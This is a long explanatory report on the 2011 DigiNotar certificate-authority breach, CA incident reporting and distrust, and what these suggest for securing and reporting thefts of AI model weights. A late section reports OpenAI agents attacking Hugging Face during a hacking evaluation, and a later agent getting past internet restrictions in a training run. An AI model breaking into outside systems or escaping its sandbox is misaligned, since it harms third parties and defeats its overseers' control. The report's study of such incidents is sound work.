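The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software, and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, which ran the software that sends signing requests to the HSM. The rogue certificates that Fox-IT identified date from 10 to 20 July. The last traces of the intruder are from 24 July.

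DigiNotar's staff discovered rogue certificates on 19 July and revoked the ones they could find. They hired a security firm, which reported on 27 July that the intruder had compromised one web server and one CA server. By the end of the month the staff thought they had contained the problem. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Chrome, which runs an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. For weeks somebody had been using a DigiNotar certificate for google.com to intercept traffic. Browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

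Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. They list traces from six of them, such as copies of the intruder's own file-exchange page in a server's browser cache. The intruder also had administrator rights over the Windows domain (a group of machines managed together) that the CA servers belonged to, and so could access the other two as well.

### Strong doors and a networked HSM

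DigiNotar protected its main HSM much as other CAs do. To reach the room that held it, staff had to pass through two doors that could not both be open at once, then use a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve each customer's application. To make a private key usable, an authorised employee had to put a smartcard into the HSM and enter another PIN.

However, the HSM received signing requests from the CA servers over the network. Once an employee had activated a key, the CA software signed each request without further approval. The intruder operated the servers from outside through a remote desktop connection, and so did not need to enter the room or deceive a second employee.

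Fox-IT reported no sign that a private key had left the HSM. The device apparently worked as its maker promised, but the intruder still obtained hundreds of signatures.

### A daily check that had stopped working

DigiNotar had an automated check that compared the certificates its servers issued with the customer records in its back office, so a certificate without a customer record would stand out immediately. The check had broken down, and nobody restored it until 19 July, nine days after the first known rogue certificate. If it had been running, staff would probably have noticed the problem by 11 July, before the intruder's later batches.

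The check could find only certificates that were still in the servers' databases, and the intruder had deleted some records. After the Gmail user's post, staff searched the CA software for the Google certificate and found nothing. A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, so staff created another certificate with the same number and revoked that one. This workaround showed that the software could issue two certificates with the same serial number, which later made it much harder to trust any of DigiNotar's certificates.

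### Logs on the compromised servers

Each CA server kept a log of its own signing. Fox-IT used these logs to identify 531 rogue certificates, 446 on the server for public websites and 85 on one that served large clients. The intruder produced most of them in a few bursts, including 198 on the public website server in four hours on 10 July.

The investigators recognised the rogue certificates by their names. The 531 shared only 53 names, including google.com, www.cia.gov and the websites of several other CAs. A rogue certificate with an ordinary name would have looked legitimate. Between 7 and 9 July, somebody apparently reissued old customer requests, and one server signed a certificate for a Dutch municipality's website twice, with two different CA keys. These certificates are not among the 531, so the count may be too low and the first misuse may have come before 10 July.

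The logs also recorded each certificate's name but not its serial number. Fox-IT found 332 of the 531 certificates in the servers' databases, and the Gmail user had published another, the Google certificate. For the remaining 198, the investigators knew only the name, so DigiNotar could not revoke them individually. Instead, from 1 September, its status service, which tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid, returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the back-office records.

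The more serious weakness was that the logs were on machines the intruder controlled. Someone stopped the log on the server for government certificates at 02:13 on 2 July, and it did not restart for eight hours. The log on the public website server has a gap of six and a half hours on 11 July. The CA software signed blocks of its log files so that staff could detect changes, and two files failed this test. But Fox-IT could not establish whether the software would detect the deletion of a whole file. The intruder might also have copied the databases and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the old copies.

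Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore treated suspicious log entries as signs of misuse, but did not take the absence of such entries as proof that no misuse had occurred.

### Serial numbers without certificates

The CA software also kept a separate database of the serial numbers it had used. Fox-IT collected every version of this database, including deleted files recovered from the disks, and compared its numbers with those of the stored certificates. If the serial number database contains 101, 102 and 103 but the certificate database contains only 101 and 103, somebody may have issued certificate 102 and deleted it.

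This comparison produced 236 unexplained serial numbers on four servers. The public website server had 203 of them, close to the 198 log entries for which the investigators had no certificate. The other 33 were on three servers whose logs contained no identifiable rogue certificates, so those logs might have been incomplete.

A serial number alone does not show the name in the certificate, which of the server's keys signed it, or when it was signed. Some of the 236 serial numbers may have come from software errors or from requests that staff abandoned. Fox-IT thought it plausible that most or all of them belonged to rogue certificates, and DigiNotar revoked them all as a precaution.

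### Requests from victims' browsers

Evidence of how the attackers used the certificates came from the victims' browsers. When a browser receives a certificate, it may send a request to the CA's status service to check whether the certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's service had logged about 27 million such requests since May. Each contained the certificate's serial number and came from an internet address that the investigators could match to a country.

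The service returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. A sample of the rest came mainly from proxies and similar relay services, which people in Iran could have been using to hide their location or get around censorship.

The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims. Many people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never checked a certificate's status. An attacker who controls a victim's connection could also block the check, and many browsers would then connect anyway.

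The pattern of requests also helped the investigators work out how the attackers had diverted the traffic. They considered three explanations:

- **Interception inside Iran's network.** This would not explain the requests from relay services abroad, whose users had encrypted connections that the interception should not have affected.
- **A change to a major DNS server.** The number of requests should then have grown steadily, but it repeatedly rose and suddenly fell.
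- **False answers planted in many DNS servers' temporary memory.** These expire after a set time, which would produce the sudden falls. They could also affect people using relays, whose devices might still look up names through a local server.

Fox-IT considered the last of these the most likely, but could not be certain without knowing more about Iran's network.

Status requests also helped to trace the intruder. The first request about a rogue Yahoo certificate came from a home connection in Iran, an hour and 50 minutes after the certificate was created. The same address appeared once in the logs of a web server the intruder used to move files. Five seconds later, that server received the same request through one of the intruder's usual proxies, so the intruder had probably forgotten to turn the proxy on.

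The requests also exposed gaps in the other evidence. Browsers or other software had sent requests about eight more serial numbers for which Fox-IT could find no certificate. Four of these were not in any recovered database, and the service had returned "good" for 320 requests about them. The attackers may have been testing, or there may have been smaller, unidentified attacks.

Until the end of August, DigiNotar's status service returned "good" or "unknown" for certificate serial numbers it had no record of, as the standard then prescribed. Large numbers of status requests about the Google certificate started arriving on 4 August, more than three weeks before DigiNotar revoked it. If staff had compared the requests with their list of issued certificates, they would have seen the attack in progress. Fox-IT recommended this comparison to other CAs.

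### Which keys could the intruder have used?

The evidence so far concerned certificates that the intruder had issued. Browser makers and the Dutch government also needed to know which keys the intruder could have used, because logs and databases under the intruder's control could not reliably show which keys had been misused. A key could sign only while it was active in the HSM, so a key that stayed inactive throughout the break-in would still be safe.

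Some of the proof that keys were active came from the lists of revoked certificates that a CA regularly publishes and signs with its private key. DigiNotar's software produced many of its lists automatically, so each log entry about a new list showed that the key used to sign it was active at the time. The intruder had little reason to forge these entries.

DigiNotar ran dozens of issuing authorities, each with its own key, on the eight servers. The table combines the findings and counts every certificate that Fox-IT found in the databases, including expired ones.

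| Server's main use | Certificates stored | Rogue certificates in the log | Unexplained serial numbers | Authorities signing lists automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public websites | 46,101 | 446 | 203 | 10 |
| Large clients | 11,671 | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| Legal signatures and government | 23,621 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Dutch Bar Association | 37,868 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DigiNotar's roots | 73 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Taxi drivers' cards | 1,348 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
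| Tests | 3,111 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Card payments (CCV) | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DigiNotar's main root key was among those that signed lists automatically. Unlike Let's Encrypt, which keeps its root keys offline, DigiNotar kept this key online, so anyone who controlled the server that managed it could sign with it.

The taxi server shows that the lists and logs could be evidence of activity, but their absence could not rule it out. The server produced no lists automatically, and its log showed no activity from 16 June to 11 July, but it had 24 unexplained serial numbers. Even a key that was inactive when the intruder arrived might not have been safe, because the intruder could have left a request on the server to wait until an employee activated the key for legitimate work.

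The HSM's log would have been the best record of what each key had signed. DigiNotar's model stored its log only briefly and erased it whenever somebody turned the device off. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so, and the log was gone by the time Fox-IT arrived. The firewall did save its log on a separate machine, and the 113 million entries for June and July helped Fox-IT follow the intruder between network segments. But the firewall recorded only traffic between segments, so it did not record exchanges between the CA servers and their HSM, which were in the same segment.

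DigiNotar could also have kept a written record of who inserted each smartcard and when they inserted and removed it, as staff do at the DNSSEC root's ceremonies. It had no record of when its cards were in use, so it could not show that any key had been inactive.

### The one exception

The only exceptions to the general finding were the authorities that DigiNotar ran for CCV, a company that handles card payments in shops. DigiNotar told the investigators that the CCV smartcard had been in a vault throughout the break-in. The server's log also showed no activity between 17 June and 22 July, although a log on a compromised machine is weak evidence.

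The intruder had full access to the CCV server and had installed a password-stealing tool on it. If DigiNotar's account is right, keeping the card in the vault protected the CCV keys even after every defence on the network had failed. This is a strong argument for removing cards when staff don't need them, although that would be impractical for a key that signs customers' certificates all day.

The evidence for this exception was weaker than the protection the vault offered. Fox-IT had only DigiNotar's word that the card had been in the vault, so it wrote that the card had "reportedly" been there. A sealed bag with a recorded number, like those used at the DNSSEC root, would have let the investigators check this claim.

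### Why the genuine certificates had to go too

The databases of the seven other servers held about 124,000 certificates, and Fox-IT had identified 531 rogue ones. Rejecting all the rest might seem excessive.

Nobody could reliably separate genuine certificates from false ones. The CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the public key and a number derived from it. A browser would accept both. Revoking the false copy by its serial number would also revoke the genuine one. If DigiNotar revoked neither, its new status service would recognise the serial number and approve both.

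Browser makers also could not accept only certificates dated before the break-in, because the intruder could have put any date on a new one. Google could later use a cut-off date for Symantec's certificates because of public certificate logs, which did not exist in 2011.

The technical standard for certificates requires a CA to revoke every certificate it has issued with a key that it knows or suspects is compromised. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out misuse of any DigiNotar key except CCV's, so they concluded that the certificates could no longer be trusted. Many customers therefore had to replace genuine certificates.

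They did not all have to do so at once. DigiNotar revoked its government and legal-signature certificates on 28 September and most of the others on 1 November. The Dutch tax administration added other security measures and kept accepting the certificates it used with taxpayers. It could do this because it controlled the system that received them, whereas a browser has to check certificates from unknown parties.

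### Evidence that nobody examined

Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 systems, about seven terabytes, but it had limited time and the ministry's priorities changed. It did not search the backup tapes or examine the workstation through which the intruder had probably entered the CA servers' part of the network. It also did not thoroughly investigate the standby site, which had its own CA servers and HSM, although the firewall had recorded suspicious traffic from there. DigiNotar could not supply a complete list of its equipment, so there may have been other machines that the investigators did not know about.

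Some of Fox-IT's tests could show only the state of a machine at the time of the test. The files that one CA server used to communicate with the HSM had suspicious dates from the night of 2 July. Fox-IT asked the HSM's manufacturer for the hashes of the original files, and the hashes of the files on the server matched them. The files were therefore genuine when Fox-IT tested them, but the intruder could have replaced them in July and later put the originals back.

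### What the auditors had certified

DigiNotar had passed its audits. In December 2008, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) reported on DigiNotar's extended validation certificates, which require stricter checks on the applicant, and included the standard warnings about what an audit can miss.

On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers' certification business confirmed that DigiNotar met a European standard for CAs that issue certificates for legal signatures. The confirmation covered certificate generation, among other services, and was valid for three years, subject to yearly follow-up audits (PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2010). The intruder broke in seven and a half months later. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported in *Operation Black Tulip* that DigiNotar's website had until recently displayed an audit report on its compliance with such standards.

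A WebTrust opinion covers a period that has already ended, but an audit certificate valid until 2013 seems to cover the future too. Anyone who checked DigiNotar in July 2011 would have found a valid audit certificate, although the auditors had based it on what they had seen by November 2010.

The published documents do not show which tests the auditors ran, so it is hard to know whether they made mistakes. Much of DigiNotar's design would have looked good in an audit. Fox-IT thought the network's layout followed best practice, and the room with the HSM was well protected. But DigiNotar's web software was outdated, an administrator's password was easy to crack, its 156 firewall rules had many exceptions, and logs were kept on the same machines as the software they recorded. An auditor who compared a sample of card activations with a written record would have discovered that there was no record.

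The Dutch Safety Board investigated how the government protected its digital communication with citizens. Its 2012 report, *Investigation Diginotar*, found negligence at DigiNotar and concluded that the government's arrangement with the company had depended too much on trust and too little on regular audits and proper oversight. This is consistent with the clean audits, because the government treated the auditors' certificates as settling the matter and did not ask what the auditors had tested.

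According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the Board recommended that public bodies account openly for their digital security, much as they already do for their finances. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the government's internal audit service (RAD), reported that the criteria for supervising CAs were unclear.

The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, also lacked information. Its decision *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* records that it received a security report on the break-in, dated 27 July, from DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee in December. By then OPTA had ended the company's registration.

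### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft had a signing key stolen, which as far as anyone knows did not happen to DigiNotar. In 2023 intruders linked to China used a Microsoft key from 2016 to forge login tokens, the signed messages that a service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. They read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department's staff noticed the intrusion in a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft at the time offered only on its more expensive plans.

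The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated, reported in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. Microsoft had first suggested that a computer crash saved a copy of the machine's memory, including the key, to a file that was then moved to a less secure network. It later acknowledged that it had not found a crash file containing the key. It also said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because of its log retention policies.

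DigiNotar's logs were on the wrong machines, and Microsoft's did not go back far enough. Despite its size and strong reasons to find the answer, Microsoft could not recreate records it no longer had.

### Ruling out a theft of weights

An AI developer that discovers an intruder in its network will have to say whether the intruder copied any model weights. Its first statement will probably be "We have found no evidence that model weights were taken." A company could write that sentence whether it had complete records or none. At DigiNotar, the log of the server that managed the root authorities contained nothing unusual, yet seven unexplained serial numbers turned up on that server.

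To rule out a theft, the developer would need records that it started keeping before the break-in, on systems that the intruder did not control. Three would be especially useful:

- **Every release of a wrapping key**, with the machine that received it and the account that asked. This would be the counterpart of the smartcard record that DigiNotar lacked.
- **Every copy of the weights**, including backups and copies on cloud providers' machines. Without this list, investigators can't know which machines to examine.
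- **The amount of data that left each machine**, recorded by network equipment that the machine's administrators cannot alter.

The last of these suits weights better than certificates, because weights are much larger. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte set of weights would take about four and a half hours to send, and that much traffic should stand out. But a thief could send 20 gigabytes a day and finish in 100 days. A developer that deleted its traffic records after 30 days would then never have records of more than 600 gigabytes of the theft at once.

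Putting the records on a separate computer would not protect them if the same administrator accounts controlled both computers. DigiNotar's CA servers were separate machines, but one set of stolen administrator rights worked on all of them. Fox-IT suggested placing a log server behind a one-way connection, so that other machines could add entries but not change them. A daily tree head, like those of the certificate logs, would also let an auditor detect later changes.

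Good records would help most with models that are not in use. Suppose a developer has retired a model and kept only an encrypted copy, and an outside record shows that nobody used its wrapping key during the break-in. The developer could then reasonably rule out theft of that copy during the break-in, even if the intruder controlled the server that stored it. The retired model's case would be similar to that of CCV's keys, but with better evidence.

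For a model in daily service, the wrapping key would be constantly active, like the keys on DigiNotar's public website server. Its record would contain thousands of normal releases, so investigators would have to rely more on traffic records and the machines themselves. Fox-IT had help from the victims' browsers in Iran, but these investigators could not expect similar help, because a stolen model running on someone else's computers does not need to contact its developer.

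## Reporting failures and withdrawing trust

DigiNotar's staff discovered rogue certificates on 19 July 2011, but the public learned of them only on 28 August, from a Gmail user in Iran. A CA that made the same discovery today would have 72 hours to report it on Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla. Members of the public could then question the CA for weeks, and browser makers would consider its answers when deciding whether to keep trusting it.

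### The public incident report

The root programs set out the reporting procedure in the Common CA Database (CCADB) *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), which they last revised in March 2026. An incident is any failure to follow the Baseline Requirements, a root program's policy, CCADB policy or the CA's own practice statement. CAs must also report every exception an auditor finds.

Anyone with solid evidence can open a report. People who fear retaliation, such as a CA's own employees, may write from an account that doesn't identify them. If publicity would help an attacker, the CA can file privately, but it must publish the report once the danger has passed.

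The CA has to meet these deadlines:

- **72 hours** after learning of an incident, to publish a preliminary report or answer one that somebody else opened. It must give the known impact and explain whether it has contained the problem.
- **14 days** after that first disclosure, to publish a full report.
- **7 days** to answer each question, even if only with a date for the real answer.
- **7 days** between progress updates, unless a root program agrees to a later date.

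The full report follows a template. The timeline must include the decisions and software changes that led to the fault, and should give times to the minute. The CA then explains each cause and why nobody noticed it earlier, and compares the case with similar ones at any CA over the previous two years. Under the heading "Where we got lucky", the CA lists anything that limited the damage by chance. Each remedy needs a due date and a test of whether it worked, preferably one outsiders can apply.

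CCADB discourages CAs from blaming others or from claiming without proof that a fault had no effect on security. A CA can ask to close its report only after it has finished the remedies and answered every question. A moderator then invites final comments.

Outsiders can compare the affected certificates with the public logs, but they can't check the CA's account of what its staff did. CCADB recommends that auditors confirm whether a CA's reports were accurate, but does not require it.

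According to Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*, Mozilla's confidence in a CA depends on the number and severity of its incidents and on the speed and quality of its response. A CA that reports many small faults well may therefore keep more of Mozilla's confidence than one that reports few faults badly.

### HARICA and a forgotten date

In July 2026 the Greek academic CA HARICA had to replace about 65,000 certificates that browsers did not object to. HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026), one of the better recent reports, includes a timeline that shows how this happened.

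In 2025 Google told CAs to drop an optional field from their certificates by 15 June 2026, and HARICA wrote that date into its practice statement. Google later postponed the change to March 2027. HARICA's staff updated their internal tickets and a public announcement but not the practice statement, so every certificate HARICA issued with the field from 15 June violated that statement.

An outsider reported this at 15:07 on 15 July, and HARICA's compliance team heard of it three minutes later. HARICA published its preliminary report the next day. On 20 July it revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes, finishing less than two hours before the five-day deadline.

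Soon after the preliminary report appeared, and before the revocation, Google's Chrome team had asked HARICA for much more. It said that proposals for extra training or human review would not count as an answer, and asked whether any software compared each certificate with the practice statement. The team also found a second contradiction. The statement required every website certificate to include the address of a status service, but HARICA had stopped including it. HARICA halted issuance and opened another report.

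HARICA published a complete list of the affected certificates and disclosed the embarrassing part of the timeline. However, the fault had gone unnoticed for a month. HARICA also misread a deadline and posted a draft without its analysis of the causes, which it promised for the last day allowed.

Both mistakes created work for customers. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech academic network, told administrators that they had to renew even certificates they had already replaced because of the first fault. This seems like a lot of disruption over an optional field. Google's team considered the fault completely avoidable and wanted CAs to build better checks instead of asking for weaker requirements.

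### Slow or incomplete reports

CFCA, a Chinese CA, published a full incident report 14 days late, and after an outsider pointed this out, it had to report the delay as a separate incident. The second report, *reporting delayed when handling incident bug #2006333*, from January 2026, was also poor. In it, CFCA preliminarily attributed the delay to a "misconception" of the guidelines, but didn't explain how its staff had misunderstood a 14-day limit.

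In August 2026 the Japanese CA SECOM reported that it had cross-signed one of its newer roots without the approval it needed from Google. Two intermediates under that root belonged to JPRS, Japan's domain registry, so the cross-signature made Chrome trust keys that another organisation held. In 2024 Google had excused SECOM from the approval form because it understood that SECOM owned all the CAs involved. SECOM had confirmed that it owned the ones named in the request, but had not mentioned JPRS.

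SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate* described all this in detail but at first listed three certificates as affected. When an Apple employee asked about the websites that used the two intermediates, SECOM replied that 53,583 of their certificates were still valid.

SECOM also chose when the 72 hours began. Google's email arrived on 21 August, but SECOM held that it "became aware" at the end of a meeting about 58 hours later. It met the deadline counting from either time, but a company that decides when it became aware can partly decide when it has to report.

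### What the archive contains

Outsiders can study the reports together because Bugzilla keeps them public. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, a briefing to the CA/Browser Forum, counted roughly 160 incidents in a year. Two other briefings, by Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, and Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, sort incidents by type:

| Type of incident | January to May 2024 | March 2026 briefing |
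|---|---|---|
| Faulty website or CA certificates | 61 (45%) | 15 (20%) |
| Late revocation of customers' certificates | 25 (18%) | 3 (4%) |
| Policy and disclosure failures | 24 (18%) | 23 (31%) |
| Faulty revocation lists and status services | 14 (10%) | 6 (8%) |
| Audit delays, failures and findings | 6 (4%) | 21 (28%) |
| Other | 6 (4%) | 7 (9%) |
| Total | 136 | 75 |

The 2024 column covers incidents open at any time in that period, while the 2026 briefing gives no period, so the shares are more comparable than the totals. Audit findings probably rose partly because CAs must report them. Late revocation became rarer after browser makers punished CAs for it, though two briefings aren't enough to show that the punishment caused the decline.

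In 2025 Wilson traced many of the late revocations to misrouted emails, unresponsive customers and misunderstood deadlines. By 2026 he was seeing fewer manual errors and more design faults in automated systems.

In its report, HARICA reviewed 13 cases, at nine CAs, in which a CA had broken its own practice statement. Of the eleven most recent, the CAs found seven themselves and outsiders reported four. This gives only a rough idea of who finds faults, because the sample is small and covers one kind of fault, which anyone can detect by comparing two public documents.

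The 2026 list has no category for a copied or misused CA key. Such a case would probably go under another heading, but the reports in the archive mostly concern what a certificate contains and when a CA acted. Outsiders can ask little about the safe where a CA keeps its key because they can't see it.

### How browser makers cut off a CA

Google now usually withdraws trust by setting a cut-off date. Chrome rejects any certificate from the CA whose earliest timestamp from a public log is later than that date. The log supplies the timestamp, so the CA can't backdate it. Older certificates keep working until they expire, giving website owners time to move to another CA. Companies can also keep trusting the CA on their own computers.

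A CA must still follow the rules after Google announces its removal. Google warned in *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2025) that it might remove a CA that broke them sooner.

| CA | Who set the date | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBALTRUST (Austria) | Mozilla | 30 June 2024 |
| Entrust (United States) | Google | 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | Google | 31 July 2025 |
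| Firmaprofesional (Spain) | Google | 30 September 2026 |
| eMudhra (India) | Google | 16 November 2026 |

Entrust's best-known fault in 2024 was leaving a link out of tens of thousands of certificates. Its initial refusal to revoke them did the company more harm than the fault. When Google announced in June 2024 that it would withdraw trust from Entrust, it cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Apple and Mozilla also withdrew trust. A critic's newsletter, *Entrust considered harmful*, reviewed the company's old reports one by one and praised a few of them.

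Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock for almost the same reasons, citing "unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. It didn't accuse either of losing control of a key. According to The Stack's *Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese, Hungarian CAs*, Chunghwa misissued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted calls to revoke them. Apple had already stopped trusting one of Netlock's roots in November 2024, according to CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates*.

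Mozilla reasoned similarly about the operator of GLOBALTRUST. In *Distrust dates for GLOBALTRUST 2020 CA*, it cited persistent issues and reminded CAs that they need enough staff to answer incidents promptly and analyse the causes thoroughly.

A CA can also accept a cut-off date instead of seeking an exemption, as Firmaprofesional (2026) did after Google contacted it about a problem that affected seven intermediates. Most removals are not punishments. Of the 33 changes that Mozilla planned to its root list for spring 2026, only one was a cut-off date of this kind. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* describes the changes as maintenance, such as retiring old roots.

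### Weak keys and unanswered questions at eMudhra

Of these cases, eMudhra's bears most directly on who can use a key. On 17 October 2026, a security researcher told Google that anyone could work out the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness. Anyone could therefore forge a certificate for any website without access to an HSM.

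Google blocked the eight keys immediately, with no grace period for the CAs' customers. A grace period makes sense when a CA is careless, but not when anybody can sign with its key.

Bugzilla already held three closed reports about how eMudhra handled keys and CA certificates:

- eMudhra's *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse* concerned a failure to reject some customer keys that it should have blocked as compromised. Google's staff had found the fault.
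- eMudhra (2025) reported that it had signed six revocation lists with the wrong private key. Another CA, Sectigo, had noticed.
- eMudhra's *Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates in CCADB* concerned CA certificates that it had created in July 2024 and disclosed late.

Mozilla's tracker marked all three as fixed, and none of them led anyone to the weak keys. A witnessed ceremony might not have revealed them either, since witnesses can't judge an HSM's random numbers.

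After the discovery, root programs and members of the public asked eMudhra how it had generated and managed its other keys. The company announced that it would leave the public certificate business. According to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, eMudhra did not answer the questions satisfactorily or show that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. Google had already removed one eMudhra root, and it now set a cut-off date for the other without claiming that its key was weak. Google expected eMudhra to show that its remaining keys were safe, and counted its failure to do so against it.

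### The power of browser makers

Critics object that browser makers write the rules, judge the CAs and sometimes compete with them. Google and Microsoft, for example, each have a root program and a CA. CESNET told its users that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla mainly control the CA/Browser Forum.

Google can also act alone. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a widely used type, P-256, from 15 March 2027, giving website owners little more than three months' notice. Google estimated that such keys had directly signed 27.5% of new certificates in November, according to UA.News' *Chrome перестанет доверять части HTTPS-сертификатов 15 марта*. Google will also limit each CA to two active website roots from September 2027, and DigiCert is moving its customers to newer roots to comply.

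Another complaint is that large CAs are harder to remove. Since 2024 browser makers have removed Entrust and several regional CAs, but none of the largest. If Google suddenly stopped trusting Let's Encrypt, a large part of the web would show warnings, and users would probably blame Chrome. Browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec, which was also very large, in stages over more than a year.

Defenders can point out that the evidence is public, so anyone can check whether browser makers treat their own CAs more leniently. Microsoft's *End Entity Certificate Mis-issuance against CPS (BasicConstraints)* (2025) covers 784 certificates that violated only Microsoft's own practice statement, and Microsoft revoked them the day after discovering them. Google's CA reports its failures on the same tracker. Each root program also decides separately, so Mozilla could drop Google's CA even if Chrome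 kept it. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) blames CAs that repeatedly fail to learn the same lesson.

These replies make favouritism easier to detect, but a CA can still appeal only to the companies that decided against it. The problem of size may shrink because removing a large CA would be less disruptive than it was in 2017. Certificates now last at most 200 days, and more websites renew them automatically.

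### What AI developers have to report

AI developers now have legal deadlines too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rules | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Root programs' rules for CAs | 72 hours | The public |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | A state emergency office, or another authority in the urgent cases |
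| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | The EU's AI Office |

A report under California's rules needs little more than a CA's preliminary report. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Signatories of the EU code provide much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the causes. They also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

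However, the public sees little of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Governments have some reason for secrecy, because a report might describe a weakness that other attackers could use. CCADB deals with the same risk by delaying publication until the danger has passed.

The reporting threshold matters even more for weights. SB 53 lists theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers someone has copied its best model might therefore have nothing to report under that clause, whereas HARICA had to report that it forgot to change a date.

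### OpenAI's Hugging Face report

OpenAI's account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is a fair test of the CA template, although the incident did not concern theft of OpenAI's own weights. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August.

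A CA that became aware of an incident on 20 July would have had to file a preliminary report by 23 July and a full report by 6 August at the latest. OpenAI's full report came 20 days after the 6 August deadline.

OpenAI did better than most CAs on outside checking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour on the same day. METR counted about 700 of about 1,200 agents joining the attack, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI alone for that figure. Many CA incident reports come with no independent account, and an auditor may comment only months later.

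But no rule required OpenAI to answer an outsider's question within a week, or to publish a test of whether its remedies had worked. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI disclosed this within five days, much faster than in July. Under the CA rules it would also have had to compare the new incident with the old one and explain why the earlier remedies had not prevented it.

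### Who could cut off an AI developer?

Root programs are powerful because everyone who relies on a CA does so through the programs' software. Google can block a CA in most running copies of Chrome within a day, and the affected websites can get certificates from other CAs. No organisation has quite this position over AI developers, though several have part of it.

**Regulators** can demand documents that customers never see. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Regulators must follow legal procedures, so they are unlikely to act within days. A government may also be reluctant to weaken a leading domestic company.

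**Cloud providers** could act fastest, because many developers depend on their machines. They also have the strongest conflicts of interest, far stronger than those of the browser makers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three cloud companies earn money by selling the models. They would also be judging the security of weights they host themselves.

**Insurers** could require an audit of access to weights before offering cover. This would work only if developers wanted the insurance enough to accept the audit, and a rich developer can bear its own losses. Insurers also care mainly about claims they might have to pay, which may not include the harm a stolen model does to third parties.

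Large customers, especially governments, could refuse to buy from a developer that does not answer questions about custody of its model weights. Many can switch to another model, much as a website can switch to another CA. But each customer knows only about its own contract, and a developer can do without any one of them. Customers would need a shared public record, like the one in Bugzilla, before they could act together.

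A cloud provider or a group of customers could apply a similar cut-off date to a developer's models. They could keep using the older models but refuse new ones until the developer had answered their questions about who can access the weights. This would put pressure on the developer without interrupting anyone's work. It would have to succeed before a theft, though, because a stolen copy couldn't be blocked the way Google blocked eMudhra's keys.

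## How custody of weights differs from custody of a key

Unlike a signing key, weights cannot be blocked after a theft. They also differ in where the owner has to keep them, how often people use them and what a thief leaves behind. Each of these three differences defeats a method that CAs rely on. Weights are easier to guard in one respect because they are so large.

### What stops working

An HSM can keep a root key inside because the device does the whole signing calculation itself. Running a model means combining each input with billions of weights, and the processors that do this need the weights in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are not yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The paper puts the largest models at hundreds of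 billions to a few trillion weights.

An auditor can state that a root key had no copies outside the HSM when it was created, but a developer running a trillion-weight model could never truthfully say that its weights exist unencrypted in only one device. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte. The NVIDIA B200, a widely used accelerator (a processor specialised for AI), has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so one running copy would need at least six B200s, and a large service runs many copies.

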